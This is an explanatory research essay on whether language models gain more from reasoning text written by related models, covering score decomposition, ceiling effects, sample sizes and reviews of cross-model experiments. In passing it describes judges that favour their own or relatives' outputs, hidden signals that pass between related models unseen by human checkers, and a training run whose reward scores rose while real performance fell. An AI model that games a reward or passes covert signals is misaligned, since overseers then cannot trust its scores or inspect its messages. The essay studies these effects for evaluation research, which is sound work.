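# Do language models help their own relatives more? Family advantage in cross-model usefulness scores

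## Producers, receivers and model families

A cross-model usefulness score measures how much a text from one language model improves the performance of another. Developers have a practical use for this score because language models now do much of their work from text that other models wrote. A planning model passes instructions to a model that carries them out, and a small, cheap model may answer a question using a larger model's worked solution. When the two models are related, such as when one company trained both, some of the improvement may depend on that relationship. An unrelated model would then gain less from the same text than the score suggests.

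In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) had four models write step-by-step solutions to GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and gave the solutions to seven other models. The four included Llama3.1-8B, from Meta's Llama line ("8B" stands for 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network), and the seven included Llama3.2-3B, a smaller model from the same line. On its own, Llama3.2-3B answered 41 of 833 questions correctly. When given a solution, it corrected 81% of its mistakes. These figures alone don't show whether a model from another family would have improved as much.

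Gemma2-2B, a Google model of similar size, answered 40 of the same 833 questions on its own and corrected 64% of its mistakes. Comparing it with Llama3.2-3B doesn't isolate the effect of family, because both percentages are averages over all four writers, and each of the two small models has one relative among the four: Llama3.1-8B for the Llama model and Gemma3-27B for the Gemma model. The 17-point difference is better evidence that Llama3.2-3B makes good use of solutions in general. The seven readers ranked in a fairly similar order whichever model wrote the solutions. Isolating the effect of family requires a separate result for every pair of writer and reader, and a way to allow for good writers and good readers.

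### The usefulness score

The *producer* is the model that writes a message. The *receiver* is the model that reads the message and then does the task. The message can be an explanation, a critique, a set of instructions or a *reasoning trace*, which is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. The usefulness score, or *gain*, is

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the message} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

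where both accuracies belong to the receiver and come from the same questions. A receiver that goes from 30% to 45% has a gain of 15 percentage points. The gain is negative if the message does more harm than good.

Researchers do not all use this formula. The percentages that Aggarwal and colleagues report are shares of the receiver's wrong answers that became right, a measure they call correctability. It leaves out right answers that the message turned wrong, so it only puts bounds on the gain. For Llama3.2-3B the bounds are close together. The model failed 792 questions, and 81% of those is about 641. If the solutions spoiled none of its 41 right answers, the gain was 77 points, and if they spoiled all 41 it was still 72. For Phi4-14B, a Microsoft model that answered 456 questions correctly on its own, a correctability of 99% is compatible with anything from a gain of 45 points to a loss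 of 10. (The loss is very unlikely with correct solutions, but the measure can't exclude it.)

Accuracy without the message may also understate what a model knows. On ARC, a set of four-option science questions, Gemma3-12B answered only 50 of 757 questions correctly on its own, while the much smaller Gemma2-2B answered 524. Random guessing would have given about 189. Gemma3-12B probably often failed to put its answer in the form that the grading program expected. Solutions from the producers then corrected 95% of its mistakes, and I suspect that much of this came from seeing the expected form and little from the science.

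A high gain can also come from *answer leakage*, in which the message states the final answer and the receiver copies it. The prompt in this experiment told each producer to finish with its final answer, so a receiver that saw the whole solution did not need to follow the reasoning. Copying inflates the gain for both related and unrelated models, and it can hide a difference between them because any receiver can copy an answer.

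### Tokens, base models and distillation

A language model processes text in units called *tokens*, often whole words or parts of words. A *tokenizer* splits the text into these tokens. Different developers use different tokenizers, so the same sentence can become ten tokens for one model and thirteen for another.

At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole text, and the *log-probability* is the logarithm of that product:

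$$\log P(x) = \sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. If a model gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the log-probability is ln 0.2, or about −1.6. With 0.5 and 0.1, it is about −3.0. A higher log-probability means the text is more predictable to the model. This matters for the family question because a model may predict a relative's wording better than an unrelated model's, even when both texts make the same point.

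Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This stage is called *pretraining*, and it produces a *base model*. They then train the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, a step called *fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights (also called parameters) and changes them. *Post-training* covers all training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

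*Distillation* is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It resembles reading a message in that one model's text affects another model's answers. But as Aggarwal and colleagues point out, distillation changes the receiving model's weights and uses a large collection of texts that developers can filter beforehand. A receiver that reads a single solution keeps the same weights and has to use the solution unfiltered. An effect found in one setting may not appear in the other.

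### What "family" can mean

People call two models members of one family on quite different grounds:

- *Same weights.* Producer and receiver are copies of one model, which then reads its own output. This is the closest possible relation.
- *Same base model.* Two developers, or two teams, fine-tuned the same pretrained network for different purposes. The two versions started from identical weights and usually keep the same tokenizer.
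- *Same pretraining data.* A developer often releases one model in several sizes. A 14B and a 32B network cannot have identical weights, but they probably learned from much the same text.
- *Same developer.* One organisation released both models. This often brings shared data and similar post-training with it, but nothing guarantees that.
- *Distillation across families.* A developer fine-tuned a base model on the outputs of a model from another line, so the student has the weights of one family and some of the writing habits of another.

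Some widely used models belong to different families under these different senses. The most important examples are the smaller DeepSeek-R1 models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The model has 671 billion parameters, far too many for most laboratories to run, and DeepSeek released six smaller models along with it. DeepSeek built each of these from another company's model, as listed in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The 1.5B and 7B versions started from Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematical version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the 14B and 32B versions started from Qwen2.5 itself. The 8B and 70B versions started from Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek then fine-tuned all six on the same collection of about 800,000 examples. The 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B models therefore have a Qwen parent by weights and a DeepSeek parent by training text.

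"Distilled from DeepSeek-R1" is a fair but loose summary, because even the DeepSeek parent is more than one model. About 600,000 of the examples are reasoning samples that DeepSeek took from an intermediate version of R1, keeping only those with correct answers. For the other 200,000 or so, which cover tasks like writing and translation, DeepSeek reused part of the fine-tuning data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

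The examples have a recognisable style. The team wanted short paragraphs and a conversational tone, and its training led R1 to write "I" where an earlier version tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. Student models trained on the examples will presumably pick up some of these habits, whether their weights came from Alibaba or Meta. Some examples also concern what the paper calls "self-cognition", presumably questions about what the model is, so a model with Qwen weights may have learned to describe itself as a DeepSeek model.

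DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B can be grouped with either Qwen2.5-14B or DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It shares its starting weights with Qwen2.5-14B and has nearly the same tokenizer (DeepSeek's model card says it slightly changed the tokenizers of the models it started from). It shares its fine-tuning text and developer with the Llama-based model. Published labels use both groupings. DeepSeek's repository for the 14B model carries the tag "qwen2", while the model's entry in the catalogue of Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives DeepSeek as the source. *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification* places the Llama-based 8B model in the "DeepSeek-R1 family".

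Models from different developers can also be closely related. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, made *OpenR1 Distill 7B* by fine-tuning a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 350,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's own 7B model was derived from essentially the same two models, but sorting by developer would class it as unrelated to Hugging Face's.

| Model | Developer | Starting weights | Fine-tuning text |
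|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 800,000 DeepSeek examples |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | Hugging Face | variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-14B | about 800,000 DeepSeek examples |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek | Llama-3.1-8B | about 800,000 DeepSeek examples |

How a study labels model families affects what its results can show. *CoT-X* (2025), a study of reasoning traces, pairs eight models with one another and sorts them into two families, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Its DeepSeek-R1 models have 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B parameters, exactly the sizes of the four Qwen-based students, so they are almost certainly the same models. If so, the weights of every model in the study trace back to Alibaba, one group's to Qwen2.5 and the other's to the later Qwen3. Better transfer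 within each group could then come from DeepSeek's fine-tuning text or from differences between two generations of Qwen. It would be weak evidence about transfer between models whose developers share nothing.

Because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has mixed parentage, a researcher could compare how much its traces help receivers that share only its weights with how much they help receivers that share only its fine-tuning text.

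### Why relatives might help each other more

The *family advantage* is the extra gain for related pairs after accounting for the producer's general quality and the receiver's general ability to benefit. Measuring it requires a *crossed design*, in which every producer is paired with every receiver on the same questions. The advantage has four main possible causes.

*Shared priors and style*: related models find the same phrasings and solution steps likely, so a receiver can follow a relative's message more easily. (This is the explanation that *CoT-X* favours for its own results.)

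A model may be capable of *self-recognition*, meaning that it can distinguish its own text, or text much like it, from other text. It may then rely on that text more.

Two models with the same tokenizer split a message into the same tokens, so the receiver gets numbers and unusual words in the same units the producer used.

A model's output may contain *hidden signals*, which are statistical patterns that mean nothing to a human reader but affect a model with similar weights. In *subliminal learning*, for example, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from outputs that never mention the trait.

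Self-recognition matters most when the receiver is a judge, a model that grades the text it reads. A judge shows *self-preference* when it grades its own outputs higher than their quality justifies, and *family preference* when it does the same for its relatives' outputs.

If a family advantage comes from a familiar layout that confuses the receiver less, it is fairly harmless, and rewriting the message in neutral language might remove it entirely. A hidden signal would be more serious, because a person who checked the message would find nothing wrong with it.

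The size of the family advantage matters to anyone who ranks models. Suppose explanations from producer A raise the accuracy of unrelated receivers by 12 points and explanations from producer B raise it by 10. If the family advantage is 3 points, an evaluator who tests both producers on a single receiver related to B will measure 13 points for B and wrongly rank it above A. If the advantage is half a point, B will score 10.5 and the ranking will be correct. The evaluator can't tell which situation applies from that one receiver's scores.

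Family advantage matters more when a developer trains a producer to maximise a receiver's gain than when the gain is only used to rank producers. A ranking contains the error once, whereas training reinforces whatever raises the score, including wording that only a relative can use. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a related problem with a different kind of score. In one training run, a reward model, a network that scores answers for helpfulness, gave higher and higher scores while performance on programming problems fell. The reward model had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1 and had learned from the judgements of DeepSeek-V3. The run doesn't show that kinship caused the failure, and an unrelated reward model might have failed in the same way. But when the reward is a related receiver's gain, training can also exploit the family advantage, which could grow even if it was small at the start.

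## Separating family advantage from content

A crossed design produces a table of usefulness scores, with a row for each producer and a column for each receiver. To separate family advantage from the other things that raise a score, write each score as a sum of four terms:

$$U(p,r) = m + a(p) + b(r) + g(p,r)$$

The score $U(p,r)$ is how much receiver $r$ gains from producer $p$'s messages, and $m$ is the average of the whole table. Producer quality, $a(p)$, is $p$'s row average minus $m$. The receiver's ability to benefit, $b(r)$, is $r$'s column average minus $m$. The pairing effect, $g(p,r)$, is what remains of $U(p,r)$ after subtracting $m$, $a(p)$ and $b(r)$, and it sums to zero along every row and column. If there is a family advantage, $g$ tends to be larger where producer and receiver are related.

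### Why the simple comparisons fail

The most natural check is to take one receiver and see whether its relative helps it more than an unrelated producer does. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$U(p,r) - U(p',r) = [a(p) - a(p')] + [g(p,r) - g(p',r)]$$

The difference no longer depends on the receiver's ability to benefit, but it still depends on the producer's quality. If the relative writes better solutions, the difference is positive even with no family advantage.

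An evaluator could instead take one producer and compare a related receiver with an unrelated one. Producer quality then cancels, but the receiver difference $b(r) - b(r')$ remains. This is probably worse, because receiver differences can be large enough to hide a family advantage of a few points. On GSM8K, Aggarwal and colleagues found that the share of errors corrected spanned 50 points across their seven receivers and only 6 points across their four producers. The producer range is small partly because they kept only questions that all four producers had answered correctly.

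Ecologists have the same problem when they ask whether a population of plants or parasites has adapted to its home habitat. Comparing one population's fitness across habitats confuses adaptation with habitat quality, and comparing several populations in one habitat confuses it with their general vigour. *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation* (Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues, 2013) recommends subtracting the average fitness of all away pairings from that of all home pairings, with habitat and population quality in the statistical model. In samples of eight from a simulated set of 100 populations with local adaptation, this test detected the adaptation 80% of the time. Comparing populations within a habitat detected it 68% of the time, and comparing habitats for each population 9% of the time. The last method did badly because the simulated habitats differed greatly in quality, much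 as receivers differ in their ability to benefit.

Family advantage is easier to separate out in panels of model judges. When judges compare answers two at a time, each comparison has a fixed amount of support to split, so every judge gives the same total and the judge term vanishes. Holding the judged model fixed and comparing judges is then enough, and Awuni, Achenie and colleagues make this correction in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). In a usefulness table, the total that a receiver can gain from messages isn't fixed, so the same correction leaves $b(r)$ in the result.

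### A worked example

Suppose families A and B each supply one producer and one receiver, and the gains in percentage points are:

| | Receiver A | Receiver B | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer A | 20 | 14 | 17 |
| Producer B | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Column average | 16.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 |

The family advantage is the average of the two related pairs minus the average of the two unrelated pairs:

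$$F = \frac{(20 + 11) - (14 + 13)}{2} = 2$$

Each producer and each receiver appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so $a$ and $b$ cancel without separate measurements.

Receiver A gains 7 points more from producer A than from producer B. Producer A's row average is 5 points higher, so 5 of the 7 points are producer quality and 2 are family advantage. Receiver B gains 3 points less from its own relative, producer B, than from producer A, because producer B's 5-point deficit in quality outweighs the 2-point family advantage. An evaluator who tested only receiver A would report an advantage of 7 points, and one who tested only receiver B would conclude that being related does harm. Comparing receivers for each producer is no better, since it gives an advantage of 6 points for producer A and −2 for producer B.

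The 2-point family advantage is 10% of the 20-point A-to-A score, so an unrelated producer as good as A would have given receiver A about 18 points. The same 2 points are 18% of the 11-point B-to-B score, so a family share means little without the total score.

All this assumes that the two families have the same advantage, but four scores determine only the average of the two advantages. If A's advantage were 4 points and B's were zero, slightly different values of producer quality and ability to benefit would produce the same table, and the family share of the 20-point score would be 20%. If B had all 4 points, the share would be zero. Estimating each family's advantage separately requires at least three families, which give nine scores to determine eight numbers: an overall level, two differences between producers, two between receivers and three advantages.

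The receivers' baseline accuracies don't affect $F$. Suppose receiver A scores 30% without a message and receiver B scores 50%. With messages from producers A and B, receiver A scores 50% and 43%, and receiver B scores 64% and 61%. Using these accuracies in place of gains gives ((50 + 61) − (64 + 43))/2, which is again 2. So if a receiver has a low baseline because it formats answers badly, as Gemma3-12B probably did on ARC, that baseline does not bias $F$. It does affect the family *share*, because a depressed baseline inflates the 20 points in the denominator.

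Correctability, the measure that Aggarwal and colleagues use, lacks this property because it divides by the number of questions the receiver failed. On GSM8K, one point of correctability corresponds to about eight questions for Llama3.2-3B and about four for Phi4-14B, so a contrast built from correctability would weight the two receivers differently.

Real families also contain different degrees of relation. If some related cells hold a model reading its own text and others hold a model reading a sibling's, a single average mixes the two. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), a study of model judges, uses separate terms for a judge's own output and its relatives' output. An analysis of a usefulness table can use the same two terms, and could add a third for models that share only their fine-tuning text.

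### Ceilings and scales

The receiver Phi4-14B answered 735 of the 757 ARC questions (97%) correctly without help, so no producer's message could raise its score by more than 2.9 points. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote a new set of questions in the style of SVAMP, a collection of simple arithmetic word problems, and Llama3.1-70B answered every one correctly on its own. No producer could improve its score, so those questions cannot be used to determine which producer suits it.

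Below that extreme, a ceiling shrinks the measured family advantage. Suppose an outsider's message adds 1.0 to a receiver's log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), and an equally good message from a relative adds 1.2. A receiver that starts at 50% reaches 73.1% with the first and 76.9% with the second, an advantage of almost 4 points. A receiver that starts at 90% reaches 96.1% and 96.8%, an advantage of less than 1 point. In the simulations of *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, the estimate of a true difference between two groups shrank towards zero near the limit of the scale, and its confidence interval narrowed. An evaluator who uses easy questions could therefore underestimate the family advantage and be too confident in the estimate.

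Ceilings can also create an advantage that doesn't exist. Suppose producer A's messages add 1.5 to anyone's log-odds, producer B's add 0.5, and family makes no difference. Receiver A starts at 50% and receiver B at 90%. The gains are:

| | Receiver A (starts at 50%) | Receiver B (starts at 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Producer A | 31.8 | 7.6 |
| Producer B | 12.2 | 3.7 |

The formula returns a family advantage of nearly 8 points only because the better producer happens to be related to the receiver with more room to improve. If the better producer were related to the stronger receiver instead, the formula would return nearly −8.

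Something like this seems to have happened in psychology research on the attentional blink, which is people's tendency to miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession. Researchers disagreed about whether a harder first target makes the blink worse. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* reports that accuracy in the different conditions converged near 100% in every experiment that found such an effect, and in none of the experiments that didn't.

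Receivers can also differ in how strongly they respond to quality, even far from any ceiling. For example, two producers might give receiver A gains of 20 and 10 points, and receiver B half as much, 10 and 5. If the better producer is related to receiver A, $F$ is 2.5 points even though there is no family effect. Spiliopoulou and colleagues allow for this in their judge study by fitting a separate slope for each judge, so that a judge whose scores rise steeply with quality doesn't look biased merely for that reason.

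Choosing questions on which the receivers start at similar, middling accuracy avoids much of the trouble. Computing $F$ again from log-odds is another precaution, and it gives zero for the table with the invented 8 points.

However, rescaling can also remove a real advantage. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the general rule that any pairing effect in which the lines on a graph don't cross can be removed by some order-preserving change of scale. The lines don't cross in the worked example, because producer A beats producer B for both receivers. Replacing the four gains with their ranks (4, 3, 2 and 1) makes the related pairs and the unrelated pairs each sum to 5, which removes the 2-point advantage.

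Only a stricter pattern, in which each receiver does best with its own relative, avoids this objection, because every order-preserving scale would then show an advantage. Some ecologists have required the corresponding pattern before calling a set of populations locally adapted. Blanquart and colleagues reject this requirement because it becomes harder to meet as more populations are included, which makes a bigger study less likely to find a real effect. The requirement would also miss the family advantage in the worked example, where producer A is better overall. Accuracy points seem the right main scale here, because users of a usefulness score care about how many questions the receiver gets right. An advantage that appears in points but vanishes in log-odds is still suspect, especially when one receiver is close to 100%.

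### How many questions and how many families

Each accuracy in the table is an estimate from a limited set of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and derives the number an experiment needs. In simplified form,

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, V}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the effect to detect and $V$ is the variance that a single question contributes to the estimate. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 and add up to 2.8.

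A right-or-wrong answer has a variance of 0.25 when accuracy is 50%. $F$ is half of a sum and difference of four cells, so if all answers are independent its variance per question is (4 × 0.25)/4, which is 0.25 again. Detecting a 2-point advantage then takes

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.25}{0.02^2} = 4{,}900$$

questions per cell, or 19,600 graded answers for the smallest possible table. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions. With that many per cell, the smallest advantage an experiment could reliably detect is about 3.9 points, and with the 833 questions that Aggarwal and colleagues kept it is about 4.9. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, has a similar warning for ordinary comparisons: with a few thousand questions, a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise.

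Assuming independence is pessimistic when all four cells use the same questions, because a question that is hard for one pair tends to be hard for the others, and the shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction. If the correlation between every two cells is 0.5, the required sample size falls by half to about 2,450. Sampling several answers to each question also reduces variance. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 1, four answers per question halve the variance of an average score, but no number of answers can remove more than two-thirds of it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining pairing with averaging lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

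Adding variants of the same question to a benchmark improves precision much less than adding new questions. MGSM contains 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, for 2,500 questions. When Miller allowed for the similarity between translations, the standard error was nearly twice the figure calculated by treating every question as independent.

Adding more questions can't substitute for testing more families. Producer A may often write numbered steps, and receiver A may follow numbered steps unusually well, for reasons unrelated to their shared family. Another pair of related models wouldn't share this quirk. Testing only the first pair on a million questions would give a very precise estimate, but it would still include the quirk's effect in the family advantage.

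Suppose such quirks vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of $s$ points, independently of one another. In a full table with $P$ families, each supplying one producer and one receiver, the standard error of $F$ cannot fall below

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{P-1}}$$

however many questions the evaluator uses. If $s$ is 3 points (a figure chosen only for illustration), the limit is 3 points with two families, 1.5 with five and 1 with ten. Detecting a 2-point advantage with 80% power would take about 19 families, and there may not be that many whose developers share neither weights nor training text.

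A table with two families also gives no estimate of $s$, because fitting the overall mean, the producer and receiver differences and the family advantage uses up all four scores. For this reason, Blanquart and colleagues advise against testing for local adaptation with only two populations. With four families, 8 of the 16 degrees of freedom remain for estimating the quirks, but the estimate is still rough. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of memory errors, treats its six models as a sample from a wider population in one analysis, and states that six give only a very imprecise estimate of how much models vary.

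Blanquart and colleagues also studied how best to divide a fixed amount of work. Testing many populations with few individuals each worked better than testing few populations with many individuals each. Testing each population at home and in just two other habitats also gave more power than a full table with the same number of pairings. For ten model families, that would mean 30 pairs instead of 100. The ecological result probably doesn't carry over in full, because a right-or-wrong answer is a very noisy measurement and extra questions are usually easier to add than extra families. Still, an evaluator choosing between a second benchmark and three more families should probably choose the families.

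### What counts as genuine content

*Genuine content* here means the part of a gain that unrelated receivers also get. In the worked example, that is 18 of the 20 points. Receiver B's 14-point gain from producer A would be too low an estimate, because receiver B gains less from every producer's messages. This definition can be applied without reading the messages to judge what they contain.

This definition is flawed because it counts leaked answers as genuine content. It is useful only if the evaluator first removes final answers from the messages, and even then a late step in a solution may give the answer away.

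A deeper objection is that some content is useful only to a reader with the right background. Suppose a producer's message is only the name of a trick from mathematics competitions. A receiver trained on the same solutions as the producer can expand the name into a proof, but a receiver that has never seen the trick gains nothing. The definition counts the entire gain as family advantage, even though the message is true, relevant and checkable by anyone who knows the trick. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude from their experiment that usefulness arises from the sender and receiver together and is not a property of the text alone.

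Their data give this some support. Receivers' agreement on which producers help most averaged 0.13 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Such low agreement suggests that general producer quality may matter little. But the four producers were also close together, at least on GSM8K, and small differences plus some noise would also lower agreement.

An experiment could test whether unrelated receivers gain less because they lack background knowledge or, more worryingly, because the message contains a pattern of word choice that only relatives pick up. Researchers could add a short explanation of the trick to the message and test the unrelated receivers again. If they then gain as much as the related receiver, the original message had real content that they lacked the knowledge to use. If the advantage comes from word choice, the explanation should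 make little difference, while a rewrite in neutral language should reduce the related receiver's gain.

Whether the distinction matters depends on what the score is for. A company that will always run producer A with receiver A gets the full 20 points whether they come from family advantage or content. Someone choosing a producer for receivers not yet known can't count on family advantage.

The definition can also count models as unrelated when they share habits. Models from different developers learn from overlapping web text, and some developers train on other companies' outputs. If the two families in a table share many habits, the unrelated cells contain part of the advantage and $F$ comes out too small. *CoT-X* may have this problem if the weights of both its groups come from Alibaba. A habit that all language models share raises every cell equally, so it becomes part of $m$ and no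 comparison between models can detect it.

Detecting a habit that all models share requires comparing them with something other than a model. To study models as judges, Spiliopoulou and colleagues had three trained human raters score every output and used the average score as the measure of its quality. A similar test of usefulness would give the messages to human readers and check whether they answer more questions correctly. However, people are an imperfect standard. The raters' agreement beyond chance was low, at 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Human readers might also give up on a long solution that a model would use without difficulty.

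A cheaper control, which needs no people, is to give the receiver a worked solution to a *different* question, with the same layout and the same way of stating the answer. This solution contains nothing that helps answer the receiver's question, so any improvement comes from the format or from being prompted to work step by step. Subtracting that improvement would leave a stricter measure of content.

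## Experiments with reasoning traces

Several research groups have paired many producers with many receivers and passed reasoning traces between them, which is the design needed to measure family advantage. Most were studying other questions, such as whether a cheap model can reuse an expensive model's reasoning, and published averages or heat maps instead of a score for each pair. Only one study separates the family advantage from producer quality and receiver ability. Its estimate, for a single receiver, is 9 points on competition mathematics and about 4 points on graduate-level science questions.

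### Same-family pairs on medical questions

*CoT-X* makes the clearest claim that related models help each other more. It tested eight models on 7,501 five-option questions from Japanese licensing exams in ten health professions. Each model wrote reasoning traces and also answered the questions using each model's traces in turn, including its own, which makes 64 pairs. The four Qwen3 models (1.7B, 8B, 14B and 32B) are close in size to the four DeepSeek-R1 models. Traces could run to thousands of tokens, so *CoT-X* shortened each one to between 64 and 1,024 tokens, either by keeping only the opening or by having Qwen3-32B condense the whole trace.

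Accuracy was highest when models read their own traces or traces from a model in the same group. Between groups, DeepSeek-R1 traces worked better for Qwen3 receivers than Qwen3 traces did for DeepSeek-R1 receivers.

The lopsidedness is not evidence about family. Averaging the 64 pairs into four blocks gives a table with two rows and two columns, and in such a table the pairing effect $g$ has the same value in both mixed blocks. Subtracting one mixed block from the other therefore leaves

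$$U(D,Q) - U(Q,D) = [a(D) - a(Q)] + [b(Q) - b(D)]$$

where $D$ stands for DeepSeek-R1 and $Q$ for Qwen3. The blocks hold accuracies and not gains, so $b$ includes how well the receivers do alone, and here the two groups are far apart. On the Japanese questions, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 13.9% alone, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 23.2% and Qwen3-32B scored 80.4%. Qwen3-8B beat DeepSeek-R1-7B by more than 40 points. (Guessing would give 20%, so the smallest model probably often failed to produce an answer that the grading program could read.) Qwen3 receivers would come out ahead in the mixed blocks even if no trace helped anyone.

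Unequal receivers are less of a problem for the main claim than they seem, because each model appears in four related pairs and four unrelated ones in each role, so $a$ and $b$ cancel from $F$. If same-family pairs have the higher average, $F$ is positive, but readers can't calculate its size because the paper shows the grid only as heat maps. The heat maps can also mislead, since capable Qwen3 receivers would produce a dark Qwen-to-Qwen block even without a family advantage.

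A positive $F$ could arise even if siblings gave each other no special help. In eight of the 32 related pairs, a model reads its own trace. If only those eight pairs had an advantage, of 8 points each, the average advantage across all related pairs would still be 2 points. $F$ could also be inflated if some models benefit more than others from better traces. *CoT-X* reports that larger receivers make better use of condensed traces. The more capable Qwen3 models may do the same and also write better traces.

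Some of the traces were wrong, which could reduce any family advantage. Related models may tend to fail on the same questions, so a relative's trace would be least useful on the questions the receiver gets wrong on its own.

The researchers saw the same blocks with Chinese and English translations of the questions, so the blocks are unlikely to be an accident of the Japanese wording. The translations add no new families, however, because all three versions compare the same two groups, whose weights probably all come from Alibaba.

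### Rewriting a trace in another model's words

To condense each trace, Qwen3-32B split it into units and scored them for qualities such as depth of reasoning and closeness to the conclusion. It then kept the best units that fit the budget and wrote short transitions between them. The receiver therefore read a version that Qwen3-32B had at least partly reworded, whichever model had written the original trace.

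Rewording should shrink a family advantage that comes from style. If Qwen3 receivers follow Qwen wording more easily, they now get that wording from DeepSeek-R1 producers as well, and the benefit moves from $g$ into $b$. Truncated traces keep the producer's own words, so if wording matters, $F$ should be larger for them than for the condensed traces.

*CoT-X* reports that condensing a reasoning trace had its biggest lead over truncating it when the model receiving it was small or came from the other family. The researchers think condensing normalises the trace's style.

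But the comparison changes more than style. With a 64-token budget, condensing kept the conclusion and key evidence, while cutting kept only the first 64 tokens of a trace that might be 3,000 tokens long. Average accuracy was 52% with condensed traces and 37% with cut ones. Much of that difference could come from receivers copying a conclusion that the cut traces no longer contained. Qwen3-32B may also have contributed its own knowledge, since its instructions let it add statements where evidence was missing.

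A cleaner test would compare $F$ before and after a model unrelated to either group rewrites each trace at full length, leaving out the answer. None of the studies here has done this.

### When the receiver can copy the answer

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, measured how much of a trace's benefit comes from copying. Two of their three producers are versions of Qwen3-4B, and the third is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Two of the four receivers, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-0.6B, are relatives of the Qwen producers. The other two are DeepSeek's Llama-based 8B model and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B.

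The researchers divided each trace into ten segments of similar length. They showed the receiver the first segment, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. In one version of the experiment, the receiver had to answer immediately, while in the other it could continue reasoning from where the trace stopped.

AIME is an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The producers solved 70% to 84% of its problems alone, and the receivers solved 16% to 46%. Complete traces removed nearly all of that difference. Averaged over all twelve pairs and both versions, the receivers were 0.17 points away from their producer's accuracy. The remaining gap was 0.46 points on MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option knowledge questions, and 3.63 points on ZebraLogic, which has logic puzzles solved by filling in a grid.

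The forced answers on AIME suggest that complete traces work so well because they state the answer. Cheng and colleagues looked at problems that the producer had solved and that the receiver got right at some stage. In 94.5% of these cases, the receiver's first correct answer came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. When Qwen3-4B wrote the traces, the curves of all four receivers nearly overlapped, whether or not the receivers were related to it.

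This overlap does not show that family is irrelevant. Qwen3-0.6B solves 16% of the problems alone and Qwen3-1.7B solves 46%, yet their curves also nearly coincide. If copying can hide a 30-point difference in ability, it can easily hide a family advantage of a few points.

The 94.5% may somewhat overstate copying. The researchers determined when the leak occurred in each AIME trace by searching for the correct number. That number can appear earlier in a calculation for some other reason, and the search then places the leak too early.

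Copying explains less on the other two benchmarks:

- On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the trace stated the answer. The receivers' curves were already apart before they had seen any of the trace, though, and kept roughly the same order for much of the way. Most of that separation is probably what each receiver already knows.
- On ZebraLogic, 40.1% came before the full solution appeared. But the trace had already given 82.8% of the grid, on average, by the time a receiver first got a puzzle right under forced answering. The receivers were probably copying much of the solution piece by piece.

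### When the receiver continues the reasoning

The AIME result reverses when the receiver can keep reasoning. In that version, 88.11% of the first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. Some of these may be problems that the receiver could have solved without help. However, Cheng and colleagues also found 494 cases where the receiver had failed without a trace and then succeeded before the answer appeared in the trace.

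A language model sorted these 494 openings by the kind of help they gave. Of the openings, 235 mainly set up an approach, such as a useful equation or a division into cases; 234 already contained concrete intermediate results; and 25 were mixed or unclear. The researchers agreed with the model's label in 42 of the 50 cases they checked. On ZebraLogic, receivers that could continue needed an average of 37.7% of the grid to first succeed, less than half of what they needed when they had to answer at once.

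Family is more likely to matter here, because the receiver must continue reasoning that another model began writing. Cheng and colleagues do not compare related and unrelated receivers, but their design would allow it. One could calculate how much more accurate the two Qwen receivers are, on average, with Qwen traces than with GPT-OSS-20B's, then subtract the corresponding figure for the other two receivers.

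AIME alone is too small for this comparison because three years of the competition contain only 90 problems. If all answers were independent, the smallest advantage the comparison could detect with 80% power would be about 18 points. A correlation of 0.5 between pairs would lower that to about 13 points, which is still far more than anyone should expect.

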